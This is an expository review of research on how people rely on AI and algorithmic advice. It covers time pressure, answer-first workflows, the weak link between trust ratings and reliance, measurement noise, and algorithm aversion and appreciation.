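Time pressure makes it harder to put effort into a decision. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine in about 60% of cases and an inferior or wrong one in the rest. In an experiment with 316 people, some had on-screen timers, including a 60-second countdown for each alien, and others had none.

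When the AI's answer appeared with the puzzle, people without timers gave the same answer as the AI in 41% of the cases where the AI's answer was not the best. People with timers did so in 59%. The researchers assigned the timers, so the two groups had no reason to differ in their trust at the start. Following the AI more often was also fairly sensible. With timers, the average time per puzzle fell from 76 seconds to 41, while the average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 out of 1. Among people working without AI, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.51.

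The effect was weaker when people had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation (36% without timers and 44% with them), perhaps because keeping their own answer was as quick as accepting the AI's. But *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) found that time pressure raised an index of reliance on AI advice from 0.49 to 0.55 among 28 pathologists assessing tissue samples. Their average confidence hardly changed (3.65 and 3.63), so a loss of confidence is unlikely to explain the increase.

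Raising the stakes does not always make people more careful with advice. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, gave 302 online workers a two-step hotel-review task modelled on the one by Schemmer and colleagues. Each person judged eight reviews under each of three conditions:

- a bonus of 50 US cents for each correct decision
- the same bonus, with a penalty of 80 cents for each wrong decision
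- the bonus only for correct decisions within 30 seconds.

One group saw no explanations, another saw highlighted words, and a third saw explanations written by ChatGPT. The penalty made people without explanations worse at resisting wrong advice. Their relative self-reliance, the share of right first answers they kept when the AI was wrong, fell by 6%. It fell by 8% among those with ChatGPT's explanations. In that group, the time limit led people to accept less right advice and more wrong advice.

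These results seem to conflict with the finding that higher pay reduces overreliance, but the difference in tasks may explain why. Higher pay helps if people can find the AI's errors by working harder. People do little better than chance at judging these hotel reviews, so extra care did little to help them find errors.

The penalty in this experiment was the same whether a mistake was the person's own or the AI's, so the experiment tested the effect of stakes, while B in the rule concerns who gets the blame. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) measured how much responsibility observers shifted to an adviser, with higher scores meaning a greater shift. When someone had followed advice to act selfishly, the average score was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. An AI may therefore protect someone from blame slightly less than a colleague would,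 but observers' judgements don't show whether people anticipate this difference when they decide.

Haduong and Smith also cite research by Gazit and colleagues, which found that the pressure of responsibility led to less appropriate reliance on AI among business managers. The research relied on managers' reports of their own behaviour rather than on observation.

Finally, some people have no usable answer of their own. In the rule, S is then close to zero, so they follow the AI even if their estimate of it is low. A participant in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) was frustrated at having to depend on the AI's judgement without enough expertise to replace it. They completed 63% of the work but rated their confidence in it at 1 out of 5. The students in Pal and colleagues' interviews who asked an AI system for help at 2 AM were in a similar position.

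### Answering before or after the AI

The design of an experiment can change trust ratings and reliance in different ways. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants saw the grades, family background and tuition debts of 15 second-year students, and decided whether each was on track to graduate or likely to drop out. The records came from a real dataset that included the outcomes. The researchers simulated an AI that was wrong about four of the 15 students, an accuracy of 73%, close to the 70% people had achieved in a pilot.

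Participants were randomly assigned to a one-step or a two-step workflow, with or without explanations. The explanations listed the three facts about the student that best fitted the prediction. The 298 people who finished then rated their trust in the AI and their own knowledge of the subject. Participants did not learn which decisions were right until the end.

Asking people for a first answer multiplied their odds of accepting a wrong AI prediction by an estimated 1.6 (p = 0.001). It may also have raised overall agreement with the AI, but that effect was smaller and less certain (p = 0.06). Neither explanations nor knowledge of the subject had a significant effect on how often people accepted wrong predictions.

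The trust ratings followed another pattern.

| Average trust rating out of 5 | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| With explanations | 3.09 | 3.34 |

The workflow and the explanations had a significant effect on trust only in combination. People who saw explanations reported more trust if they had answered first. A company testing explanations in a two-step trial could therefore conclude that they raise trust, then find the opposite in a one-step product.

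People who thought they knew the subject well reported more trust in the AI but did not follow it significantly more often. They gave higher ratings in the two-step workflow, while people who knew little gave higher ratings in the one-step workflow. Spillner and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people may have trusted the AI because it confirmed their own reasoning.

Trust ratings correlated at only 0.25 with each of the agreement rate and the switch rate, so differences in trust account for about 6% of the variation in either one. The agreement and switch rates correlated at 0.70 with each other, but they could still differ when someone's first answers often matched the AI's. In the two-step groups, 67% of first answers were right. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, about 58% of their first answers would have matched its predictions before they saw any of them (0.67 ×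 0.73 + 0.33 × 0.27). The final agreement rate across all groups was 73%.

The finding that two steps increased overreliance needs more testing, because it depends on four wrong predictions, which were the same for everyone, and participants had nothing at stake. Zana Buçinca and colleagues had earlier found that asking people to answer first reduced overreliance. In the alien puzzles, people under time pressure also overrelied less when they answered first (44%) than when they saw the AI's answer immediately (59%). The results may differ because people could check their puzzle answers against the rules, whereas nobody could be sure which student would drop out.

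### Agreement without influence

Experienced professionals often agree with an AI because both are good at the job. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) examined this in four medical studies that used two-step trials and included more than 15,000 decisions. It reports 330 clinicians, although the four groups it describes add up to 314.

The researchers define AI influence as the power of a system's output to change a person's mind, including how confident they are. One of their measures is the influence index:

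influence index = agreement between the final decisions and the AI − agreement between the first decisions and the AI.

Both terms measure agreement, corrected for chance, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The index is positive if clinicians moved towards the AI's answers after seeing them, whether or not those answers were right.

| Study | Clinicians | Final agreement with the AI | Cases in which they switched to the AI's answer | Influence index |
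|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 72% | 19% | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 3% | 0.00 |

This table gives switches as a share of all cases, including those where the clinician and the AI agreed from the start. Agreement was almost the same for X-rays and MRI scans, but clinicians switched to the AI's answer about six times as often with X-rays. The radiologists reading MRI scans were right 79% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 80%. If their errors were independent, they would agree in about 67% of cases without any advice. These radiologists also resisted good advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, the odds of their keeping their diagnosis were about seven times the odds of their correcting it.

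In the ECG study, clinicians received the AI's diagnosis first and an explanation afterwards. After the diagnosis alone, novices switched to the AI's answer in 25% of cases and experts in 6%. Their agreement rates were much closer, at 82% for novices and 72% for experts, so agreement reflected little of the difference in how much the advice affected them.

The exact index values should be read with caution. Campagner and colleagues report an overall index of zero for MRI scans but positive values, from 0.03 to 0.18, for every subgroup. The X-ray result comes from seven clinicians and 12 images. In the endoscopy study, clinicians watched each video again when they received the AI's advice, so the second viewing may have caused some of the changes. The difference between the X-ray and MRI studies is still clear from the switches alone, and it would not have appeared in the agreement rate.

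### Equal accuracy through opposite changes in reliance

Measuring whether people make better decisions does not show how they used the AI either. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary experiment on two types of explanation. The decisions are yes/no questions, so overriding a wrong answer always produces a right one. The table shows their example for 100 cases, 70 of which the AI gets right.

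| | No explanation | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI when it is right | 35 | 30 | 60 |
| Follow the AI when it is wrong | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Override the AI when it is wrong | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Override the AI when it is right | 35 | 40 | 10 |
| All answers followed | 50 | 30 | 90 |
| Right final decisions | 50 | 60 | 60 |

Without explanations, people can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and they follow half of each. Explanation 1 leads them to reject every wrong answer but also more than half of the right ones. Explanation 2 leads them to accept nearly every answer, including all the wrong ones. Both explanations raise the accuracy of people's decisions from 50% to 60%.

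Explanation 2 works because the AI is right more often than not, so people gain by following it more even if they cannot judge its answers. If they followed a random 90% of its answers, they would be right in 66% of cases (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). They do worse than that with explanation 2 because the few answers they reject are all correct. With explanation 1, they do much better than the 42% they would get by following a random 30% of the answers. With either explanation, they would do better by accepting every answer, which would make them right 70% of the time.

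A developer who measured only accuracy would consider the two explanations equally good. People could reject more answers because they trust the AI less or because they have become better at finding its mistakes, so a developer who measured only acceptance might mistakenly conclude that explanation 1 destroyed trust and explanation 2 increased it. If the developer later improved the AI, people given explanation 1 would reject many of its right answers unless they changed how they used it, while people given explanation 2 would benefit from most of the improvement.

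### What random assignment leaves open

Researchers who use behavioural measures can reply that experiments control for these other causes. If they assign people at random to two versions of a system, the groups should have similar skill, self-confidence and willingness to make an effort, so a difference in acceptance beyond what chance would produce must come from the version. Researchers can also keep conditions the same for everyone. Haduong and Smith gave no feedback after the practice reviews, so that trust would stay constant, and chose a task so hard that skill would matter little.

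This reply is correct about whether a version changed acceptance, but doesn't explain how. An explanation could increase acceptance by raising someone's estimate of the AI, making its answer easier to check or making them doubt their own answer. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, random assignment shows that the two-step workflow increased acceptance of wrong predictions, but not that trust was the reason. The workflow had no overall effect on trust ratings, which suggests that it wasn't.

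Comparisons between people are harder, because researchers cannot assign someone a different character. In an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who overrelied in the first ten minutes tended to overrely in the last ten, which suggests a lasting difference between people, at least over 20 minutes. It could be a difference in trust, but people who doubt themselves or dislike effort would show the same pattern. Participants' answers to short personality questionnaires did not significantly predict overreliance.

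Acceptance rates are also hard to compare between tasks. Schoeffer and colleagues applied their method to earlier studies and found that people followed 86% to 88% of the AI's answers in one and 56% to 61% in another. The AI was right 67% of the time in the first study and 57% in the second. People in the first study were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, perhaps because the task was more complex or participants' backgrounds differed. Given these differences, the higher acceptance rate in the first study is weak evidence that people there trusted the AI more.

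Companies that compare products usually have even less control. Suppose staff accept 98% of the drafts from one payments tool and 80% from another. The first tool may handle simpler invoices, or its users may be new employees who hesitate to correct it. A firm could remove these differences by giving both tools the same invoices and assigning staff to the tools at random. If staff still accepted more drafts from the first tool, they might trust it more, or its drafts might be easier to check.

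## How closely trust ratings track reliance

Spillner and colleagues' correlation of 0.25 between trust ratings and following the AI comes from a single experiment. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the wider research on automation and found that the correlation between people's trust and their dependence is usually low. They use "dependence" broadly, to include complying with alarms, relying on an alarm's silence and switching a machine on. In experiments that varied how often the automation was right, greater accuracy raised both trust ratings and dependence, but it raised the ratings about twice as fast.

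Researchers often merge two questions. One is whether more trusting people rely on AI more than less trusting people. The other is whether a person relies on it more when their own trust rises. The answers can differ, as the table shows for two imaginary colleagues who use the same AI system for three weeks.

| | Trust rating out of 10 | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Farah, week 1 | 7 | 20% |
| Farah, week 2 | 8 | 30% |
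| Farah, week 3 | 9 | 40% |
| Goran, week 1 | 3 | 50% |
| Goran, week 2 | 4 | 60% |
| Goran, week 3 | 5 | 70% |

Farah and Goran both switch to the AI's answer more often as their trust rises. Farah always trusts the AI more than Goran does, but she always switches less because she has done the job for years and is usually sure of her own answer. If a researcher pooled the six rows, the correlation between trust and switching would be −0.63, although it is +1 for each person.

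### Do more trusting people rely more?

Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, includes a detailed earlier review of the same question. Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of that field's main conference for articles on trust combined with dependence, compliance or reliance. Patton kept only articles that measured trust with a questionnaire and dependence through behaviour, and left out those that reported only how accurate people were. Patton found 14 articles on trust and dependence in general, four that varied workload and six that varied the automation's accuracy.

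Ten articles supplied 25 correlations between trust and dependence. They range from −0.23 to 0.71, and eight are negative. Patton gives the average as 0.15 in the results and 0.13 in the discussion. Weighting the listed correlations by sample size gives about 0.16, so the discrepancy matters little. At 0.15, differences in trust account for about 2% of the variation in dependence.

The average is less reliable than 25 results might suggest. One study by Chien and colleagues supplies five of the correlations and about half of the total weight. The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from only six people, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.97. The average is also slightly too high because it leaves out an unreported result. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer found that people with more trust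 in a warning system relied more on its green "let pass" signals (r = 0.31), but found no significant correlation between trust and compliance. They gave no figure for the second result, so Patton could include only the first.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found stronger correlations. Psychology students steered a simulated ship through 40 encounters with another vessel while a decision aid advised them to turn or stay on course. Among the 72 students in the first experiment, trust correlated at 0.45 with how often they followed the aid. Patton's average already includes this result, which was published earlier in a shorter paper. In the second, with 56 students, the correlation was 0.59 for those who saw the aid's confidence level and 0.67 for those who did not. Even the highest correlation leaves more than half of the variation in behaviour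 unexplained.

The students rated their trust only after the last encounter, in a questionnaire that also asked whether they had followed the aid's advice. Someone who remembers following most of the advice may conclude that they must have trusted it. Patton mentions an early suggestion by Sheridan that dependence raises trust, because people want to trust what they depend on. Some of the correlation may therefore exist because the students' reliance on the aid affected their ratings.

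Research on conversational AI has also found a weak link between trust ratings and reliance. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38% and 44% of participants changed a decision from approval to rejection after talking to an AI. Trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance with a standardised coefficient of 0.21 (p = 0.04), only slightly higher than the 0.18 for knowledge of AI.

### Pilots who did not act on their ratings

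In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) found no significant link between trust ratings and reliance. At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, 17 Army aviators each completed four simulator trials of about five minutes. They monitored systems, handled communications, tracked a target and managed resources at the same time. They could turn on automation for any task at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70% accurate in two trials and 90% accurate in the other two.

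Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they filled in a 12-item questionnaire about their trust in the automation they had just used. Those with a stronger general tendency to trust automation gave higher ratings after the trials (p = 0.047). But neither questionnaire predicted how long they kept the automation on (p > 0.48), whether they turned it on without a prompt (p = 0.74 for the general tendency and 0.99 for the post-trial ratings) or whether they followed a prompt (p = 0.72 and 0.39).

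The task mattered much more. The aviators turned on automation without a prompt in 87% of trials for resource management and 75% for tracking, but in only 37% for communications and 35% for system monitoring. They also followed prompts more often when their workload was higher.

Ranes and colleagues conclude that beliefs and behaviour are unrelated in this setting, but their sample of 17 people is too small to establish that. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. A study would need about 350 people to have a good chance of detecting Patton's average correlation of 0.15. The repeated trials add some information, but the experiment cannot distinguish a weak link from none, and it could easily have missed a moderate one.

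### Does a person rely more when their trust rises?

To measure how closely trust ratings track reliance, researchers need to ask people about their trust repeatedly, preferably before each decision. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, did this with three groups. Two groups of 30 people answered science questions, one with an AI whose stated confidence matched its accuracy and the other with an overconfident AI. In the third group, 20 doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms.

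Each participant worked through 30 problems in a two-step workflow. After each problem, they learned whose answer was right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. For problems on which the participant and the AI initially disagreed, Srinivasan and Thomason checked whether the trust rating from the previous problem predicted a switch to the AI's answer.

The correlations between trust and the switch rate ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across the three groups. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's incorrect diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

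These correlations are far higher than Patton's average, but
 the two aren't comparable because Srinivasan and Thomason calculated the switch rate at each level of trust and correlated those averages with the ratings. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose the switch rate rises evenly from 25% at a trust rating of 0 to 75% at a rating of 10, with equally many decisions at each level. The correlation between trust and the 11 averages would be 1, but the correlation between trust and the individual decisions would be only about 0.32, so trust would explain about a tenth of the variation in those decisions.

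The researchers also pooled everyone's decisions, and they acknowledge that people with generally low trust supply more of the low-trust decisions. The pattern could arise because trusting people switch more, because each person switches more when their trust is high, or both. In addition, when people learn from feedback that the AI was right and they were wrong, their trust in it may rise while their confidence in themselves falls, and either change could cause the next switch.

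*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), on how people judge financial advice delivered through AI, separates the two questions by splitting each trust rating into the person's own average and the distance from that average on a given occasion. When people's trust was above their own average, their reliance also tended to be higher (coefficient 0.53, p < 0.001). Comparing people with themselves also avoids the problem that one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 5. But to the extent that the reliance scores depend on people's own reports, the coefficient will overstate the link with behaviour.

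### When the automation gets better or worse

Patton and Wickens' second finding is about how a group's average trust and dependence respond when the automation changes. Patton's dissertation had found that the two consistently moved in the same direction when researchers varied accuracy, but the articles reported too little to calculate by how much. The 2024 review quantified the changes, and Pharmer and colleagues describe the effect on trust as more than twice the effect on dependence.

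When a company compares two versions of a tool and one is clearly more accurate, acceptance and trust will probably both be higher for that version. But the difference in acceptance will tend to understate how much people's opinion of the tool has changed.

The same may be true when an AI makes mistakes. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies of AI advice. In the only one that deliberately introduced errors, by Klingbeil and colleagues, reliance fell less than trust ratings did. One experiment is weak evidence, but it suggests that people may lose trust in a system and still follow its advice.

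The pattern can also reverse. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had 80 online workers judge whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, in a 51 to 49 ratio. Each person completed 300 two-step trials with an automated aid. The aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in six stages for half of the workers and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half. The workers rated their trust after every ten images.

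Trust ratings stayed flat in both groups. The switch rate rose by about two percentage points per stage in one group and fell by about three in the other. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was (p < 0.001). Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback they needed to judge their own performance.

People's behaviour could have changed even if nobody noticed a change in the aid's accuracy. An aid that is always right disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and those may be the images they were least sure about. An aid that is right half the time also disagrees with many correct answers. People who switched to the aid's answer when they were unsure would then switch more often with the more accurate aid, even if their trust had not changed.

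### Could noisy measures hide a strong link?

A defender of behavioural measures can object that low correlations prove little, because noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them. Psychologists call this attenuation. Its size depends on each measure's reliability, which here means the share of variation in the scores that reflects real differences between people instead of chance:

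observed r = true r × √(reliability of rating × reliability of behaviour).

If the true correlation is 0.6, the rating has a reliability of 0.8 and the behavioural measure has a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.4), or about 0.34. A link that explains 36% of the variation therefore appears to explain only about 12%.

A reliability of 0.4 is realistic when each person makes few decisions. Suppose people's true switch rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so the variance between people is 0.2² = 0.04. If each person's score comes from four disagreements with the AI, as the ratios in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment do, chance adds a variance of about 0.21 / 4 = 0.053. The reliability is then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.053), or about 0.43. With 40 disagreements it would be 0.88.

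The objection is therefore reasonable for short experiments. Dividing an observed correlation by √(0.8 × 0.4) reverses the calculation and raises Spillner and colleagues' 0.25 to about 0.44. But the same correction raises Patton's average only from 0.15 to 0.27, which accounts for just 7% of the variation. For noise alone to reduce a true correlation of 0.6 to 0.15, the two reliabilities would have to multiply to about 0.06. If the rating's reliability were 0.8, the behaviour's would be 0.08, so 92% of the variation in how often people followed the automation would be due to chance. That is hard to believe for a study like Pharmer and colleagues', which had 40 decisions per person.

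Noise may also explain part of the finding that trust rises twice as fast as dependence. Effect sizes usually express a change in standard deviations, and a noisier measure has a larger standard deviation, so the same change gives a smaller effect size. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.8 and the behaviour 0.4, equal changes would look √(0.8 / 0.4), or about 1.4, times as large in the ratings, which would explain much of a two-to-one gap but not all of it.

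Another possible cause of low correlations is a restricted range. Participants in an experiment usually use the same system after reading the same instructions, so their trust may vary less than it would among people in general. If u is the spread of trust in the study divided by the spread in the wider population, then

r in the study = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²).

With a true correlation of 0.6 and half the usual spread (u = 0.5), the observed correlation would be about 0.35. The range of behaviour can be narrow too. If everyone in an office accepts between 96% and 100% of a tool's drafts, there is almost no variation for trust to predict. This defence is limited, because acceptance rates in that office still won't show which people trust the tool, whatever the correlation would be elsewhere.

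### A rating of the system and a decision about one case

Ratings and behaviour also tend to differ in scope, since most questionnaires measure trust in a system as a whole. The aviators gave one set of trust ratings per trial for automation that covered four tasks, but they turned it on more than twice as often for managing resources as for monitoring systems, so no single rating could match both rates.

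Researchers can narrow this gap by counting behaviour over many varied cases, which brings the measure closer to a general tendency. They can also ask people how confident they are that the AI is right about a particular question. Srinivasan and Thomason note that some studies do this, though their own asked about the AI's general ability. A case-by-case rating should predict the decision better, but if people have already seen the answer, the rating also reflects how good that answer looks.

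Questionnaires also differ from one another. Patton cites a count of more than 30 ways of measuring trust in automation, and *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) found that two trust scales measure different things. A study may therefore find a low correlation between trust and reliance because it used the wrong questionnaire for the behaviour. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* also reports that the link between ratings and behaviour varies widely, and that it has been stronger in more complex combat systems and unfamiliar situations. People in such situations may have little to go on except their general expectation.

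### Which is the better measure of trust?

A weak correlation shows that ratings and reliance are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show which is the better measure of trust, because correlation is symmetric. Ranes and colleagues nevertheless respond to their result by calling for trust measures that "capture behavior rather than belief". They adopt Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, so a gap between attitude and behaviour is no reason to prefer measuring behaviour. Their own data give a reason for caution about behavioural measures, since the aviators used the automation about equally whether it was right 70% or 90% of the time.

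A better test of a measure is whether it changes when people have good reason to change their trust. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes a 12-item and a three-item questionnaire whose scores both changed when researchers varied how trustworthy a system was. The faster rise in ratings that Patton and Wickens found also favours questionnaires. The flat ratings that Holland and colleagues found count against questionnaires, as does the risk that participants guess what the researcher wants.

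Patton suggests a third measure, how often people check on the automation. The average correlation between trust and monitoring, mostly measured by eye movements, was −0.31, so people with more trust tended to check less. Measuring monitoring would let researchers follow trust from moment to moment without interrupting anyone. But the average comes from three correlations in two studies, with 41 people in total. In another study that Patton describes, by Karpinsky and colleagues, people looked at the automated task less as their workload rose, even though their trust was falling.

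Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether a system could work out a user's trust without asking. They tried several methods of estimating trust ratings from features of the interaction alone, and none could accurately identify when trust was low or high. They had the history of each person's decisions and knew which answers were right. A company that has only a log of accepted suggestions knows less, and would have to ask its users how much they trust the system.

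## Deciding whether to adopt a tool

Someone deciding whether to adopt a tool has to estimate how good its answers will be on average and how often it will make a serious mistake, because they cannot judge its future answers one by one. They also have to consider the effort and expense of switching and compare the tool with the alternatives.

Suppose the office manager's month with the payments tool was a trial, and the firm must now decide whether to buy the tool for a year. A rough calculation is

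gain from adopting = N × (s − m) − N × r × L − K

where

- N is the number of payments the tool will handle
- s is the saving per payment, compared with preparing it by hand
- m is the average cost per payment of errors that the manager catches and corrects
- r is the chance that a payment contains a serious error that the manager misses
- L is the loss from such an error
- K is the cost of switching, including setup and training.

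The firm makes 2,400 payments a year. The tool saves 1.50 dollars per payment, corrections cost 0.30 dollars per payment, a serious error costs 5,000 dollars, and switching costs 1,000 dollars. If the manager misses a serious error in one of every 10,000 payments, the firm gains 2,400 × 1.20 − 2,400 × 0.0001 × 5,000 − 1,000 = 680 dollars. If the manager misses one in every 5,000 payments, the firm loses 520 dollars.

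The trial hardly helps the manager decide which rate is right, because the chance of processing 200 payments without missing a serious error is 98% at the lower rate and 96% at the higher one. And if the manager did miss one, the log would record it as an acceptance.

The manager's trust in the tool affects the estimates of m and r. The other quantities can change the decision even if trust stays the same, and so can the available alternative. For example, a free service from the firm's bank that would save 900 dollars a year is better than a tool that gains 680.

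### Rejecting the better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied a small version of this commitment in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their first experiment, 361 people played business school admissions officers and forecast how successful real past students had been, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes from the same information.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each with the true result. Another made 15 forecasts and learned the results. A third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten forecasts, and nobody could change their choice partway through. The bonus was one dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

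Over the ten forecasts, the model missed by an average of 22.1 percentiles, compared with 26.6 for the participants, and would have earned them an average of $1.78 instead of $1.38. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues' test result implies a gap of about 37 to 41 percentage points between people who saw both sets of forecasts and people who had not seen the model's, assuming that 30% to 70% of them chose the model overall. The gap remained significant among people who had seen the model outperform them. Seeing their own errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

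Dietvorst and colleagues call this reluctance to use a better algorithm "algorithm aversion". The table shows what each group in the first experiment believed. A "close" forecast is one within five percentiles of the truth.

| What people had seen | Confidence in the model (1 to 5) | Confidence in themselves (1 to 5) | Share of the model's forecasts they thought close | Share of their own forecasts they thought close |
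|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither set of forecasts | 3.04 | 2.70 | 47% | 37% |
| Their own forecasts | 3.17 | 2.47 | 48% | 27% |
| The model's forecasts | 2.49 | 2.60 | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 | 37% | 32% |

Based on the bonuses, only about 18% of the model's forecasts were close, compared with 14% of the participants' own. People who had not seen the model at work expected far too much of it, so losing confidence after seeing its forecasts was partly a sensible correction. The mistake was in how people chose between the model and themselves. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though they still thought it was close more often than they were.

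Lower confidence in the model explained only part of the effect. People who had seen the model err were still less likely to choose it after the researchers controlled for the difference between participants' confidence in the model and in the human. Participants rated their confidence after choosing, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify their choice.

Rare bad errors may have mattered too. In a later experiment with 1,036 people, the task was to rank US states by their number of airline passengers. Those who had seen the model's forecasts thought a "really bad estimate" was more likely, with an average rating of about 4.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.8 for the others.

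People also thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That would be a good reason to prefer a human for a long run of cases, but participants got no feedback during the ten forecasts that counted, so they had little chance to improve.

Even this choice depended on more than what people thought of the model. In another experiment, 206 people saw both sets of forecasts, and the researchers varied how close a forecast had to be to earn the bonus. Those who needed only to be within 20 percentiles chose the model less often than those with stricter targets. They were about as confident in the model as the others (2.84 versus 2.73 out of 5), but more confident in themselves (3.20 versus 2.67).

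### Giving more weight to the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the actual weight. Half read that it came from an algorithm, and half that it was the average estimate of people in an earlier experiment.

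The average weight on advice, which measures how far people move towards it, was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people (p = 0.003). The advice was the same number in both cases, so only the label can explain the difference. Logg and colleagues found the same pattern when 215 people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 and 0.21) and when 286 people predicted how much a stranger would like a possible date (0.38 and 0.26). They also asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, and on average the researchers expected people to give less weight to the algorithm's advice than to other people's.

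"Algorithm appreciation" means only that people prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's. A weight of 0.45 on the algorithm's advice still leaves 0.55 on the person's own guess. If people weight each estimate by how precise they think it is, they considered the algorithm about 0.8 times as precise as themselves (0.45 / 0.55).

In a later experiment, 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source and ended up less accurate than members of the public who received the algorithm's advice. Someone who counted only how often they followed the algorithm might think the professionals distrusted algorithms in particular.

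### How far the measure explains the difference

Logg and colleagues' third experiment partly tests whether people welcome algorithms when advice comes one answer at a time but reject them when they have to commit, because it measured a choice instead of weight on advice. They took the airline passenger task from Dietvorst and colleagues and told 403 people about a model built by experienced analysts. Participants chose whose forecast would set their bonus before they saw any information about the state they had to rank. Of those choosing between the model and another participant, 88% chose the model, as did 66% of those choosing between the model and themselves.

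People therefore preferred the algorithm even when they had to choose before seeing its answer. However, the choice covered only one forecast, and nobody had seen the algorithm make a mistake. The table compares the two lines of research. The figures in its last three rows are estimates from Dietvorst and colleagues' test results, made the same way as the estimate above.

| Measure | Had people seen the algorithm's errors? | Rival to the algorithm | Result |
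|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on advice about a photograph | No | Other people | 0.45 for the algorithm, 0.30 for people |
| Choice for one forecast about a state | No | Another person | 88% chose the algorithm |
| Choice for one forecast about a state | No | Oneself | 66% chose the algorithm |
| Choice for one forecast about a state | Yes | Oneself | Share choosing it was 12 to 16 points lower than without seeing its forecasts |
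| Choice for ten forecasts about students | Yes | Another person | 22 to 24 points lower |
| Choice for ten forecasts about students | Yes | Oneself | 37 to 41 points lower |

Seeing an algorithm make errors explains more of the disagreement than the measure does. Logg and colleagues note that people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who had not seen any forecasts either preferred the model or were indifferent, which agrees with their own results. Adoption also depends on whose judgement the algorithm would replace. In Logg and colleagues' experiment, the share choosing the algorithm was 22 percentage points higher when the alternative was a stranger's judgement rather than the participant's own, although confidence in the algorithm was almost the same (3.80 and 3.72 out of 5). People with similar trust in a tool can therefore adopt it at very different rates.

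The estimated falls are larger where the choice covered ten forecasts. This may be because people are more cautious about committing to a longer run, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The ten-forecast choices took place in a laboratory with a model that was only modestly better than people, whose average error was about 21% larger than the model's. The single-forecast choices took place online with a model that had a greater advantage, as people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

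Neither paper measured weight on advice after people had watched an algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's follow-up to their aversion experiments, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), comes closer to a fair test of the measure. They asked 288 people to forecast the percentiles of 20 high school students on a maths test. All of them learned that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers randomly assigned some people to choose between using only the model's forecasts and only their own. Others saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

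Only 32% of those who had to choose whether to adopt the model did so. But people who could use it freely gave forecasts an average of 8.2 percentiles from the model's, compared with 18.7 among people who forecast without seeing the model's. Access therefore reduced the average distance by about 56%. Results were similar in a repeat with 1,040 people and the airline passenger task, where 47% of those who had to choose adopted the model and free use reduced the distance by about 67%.

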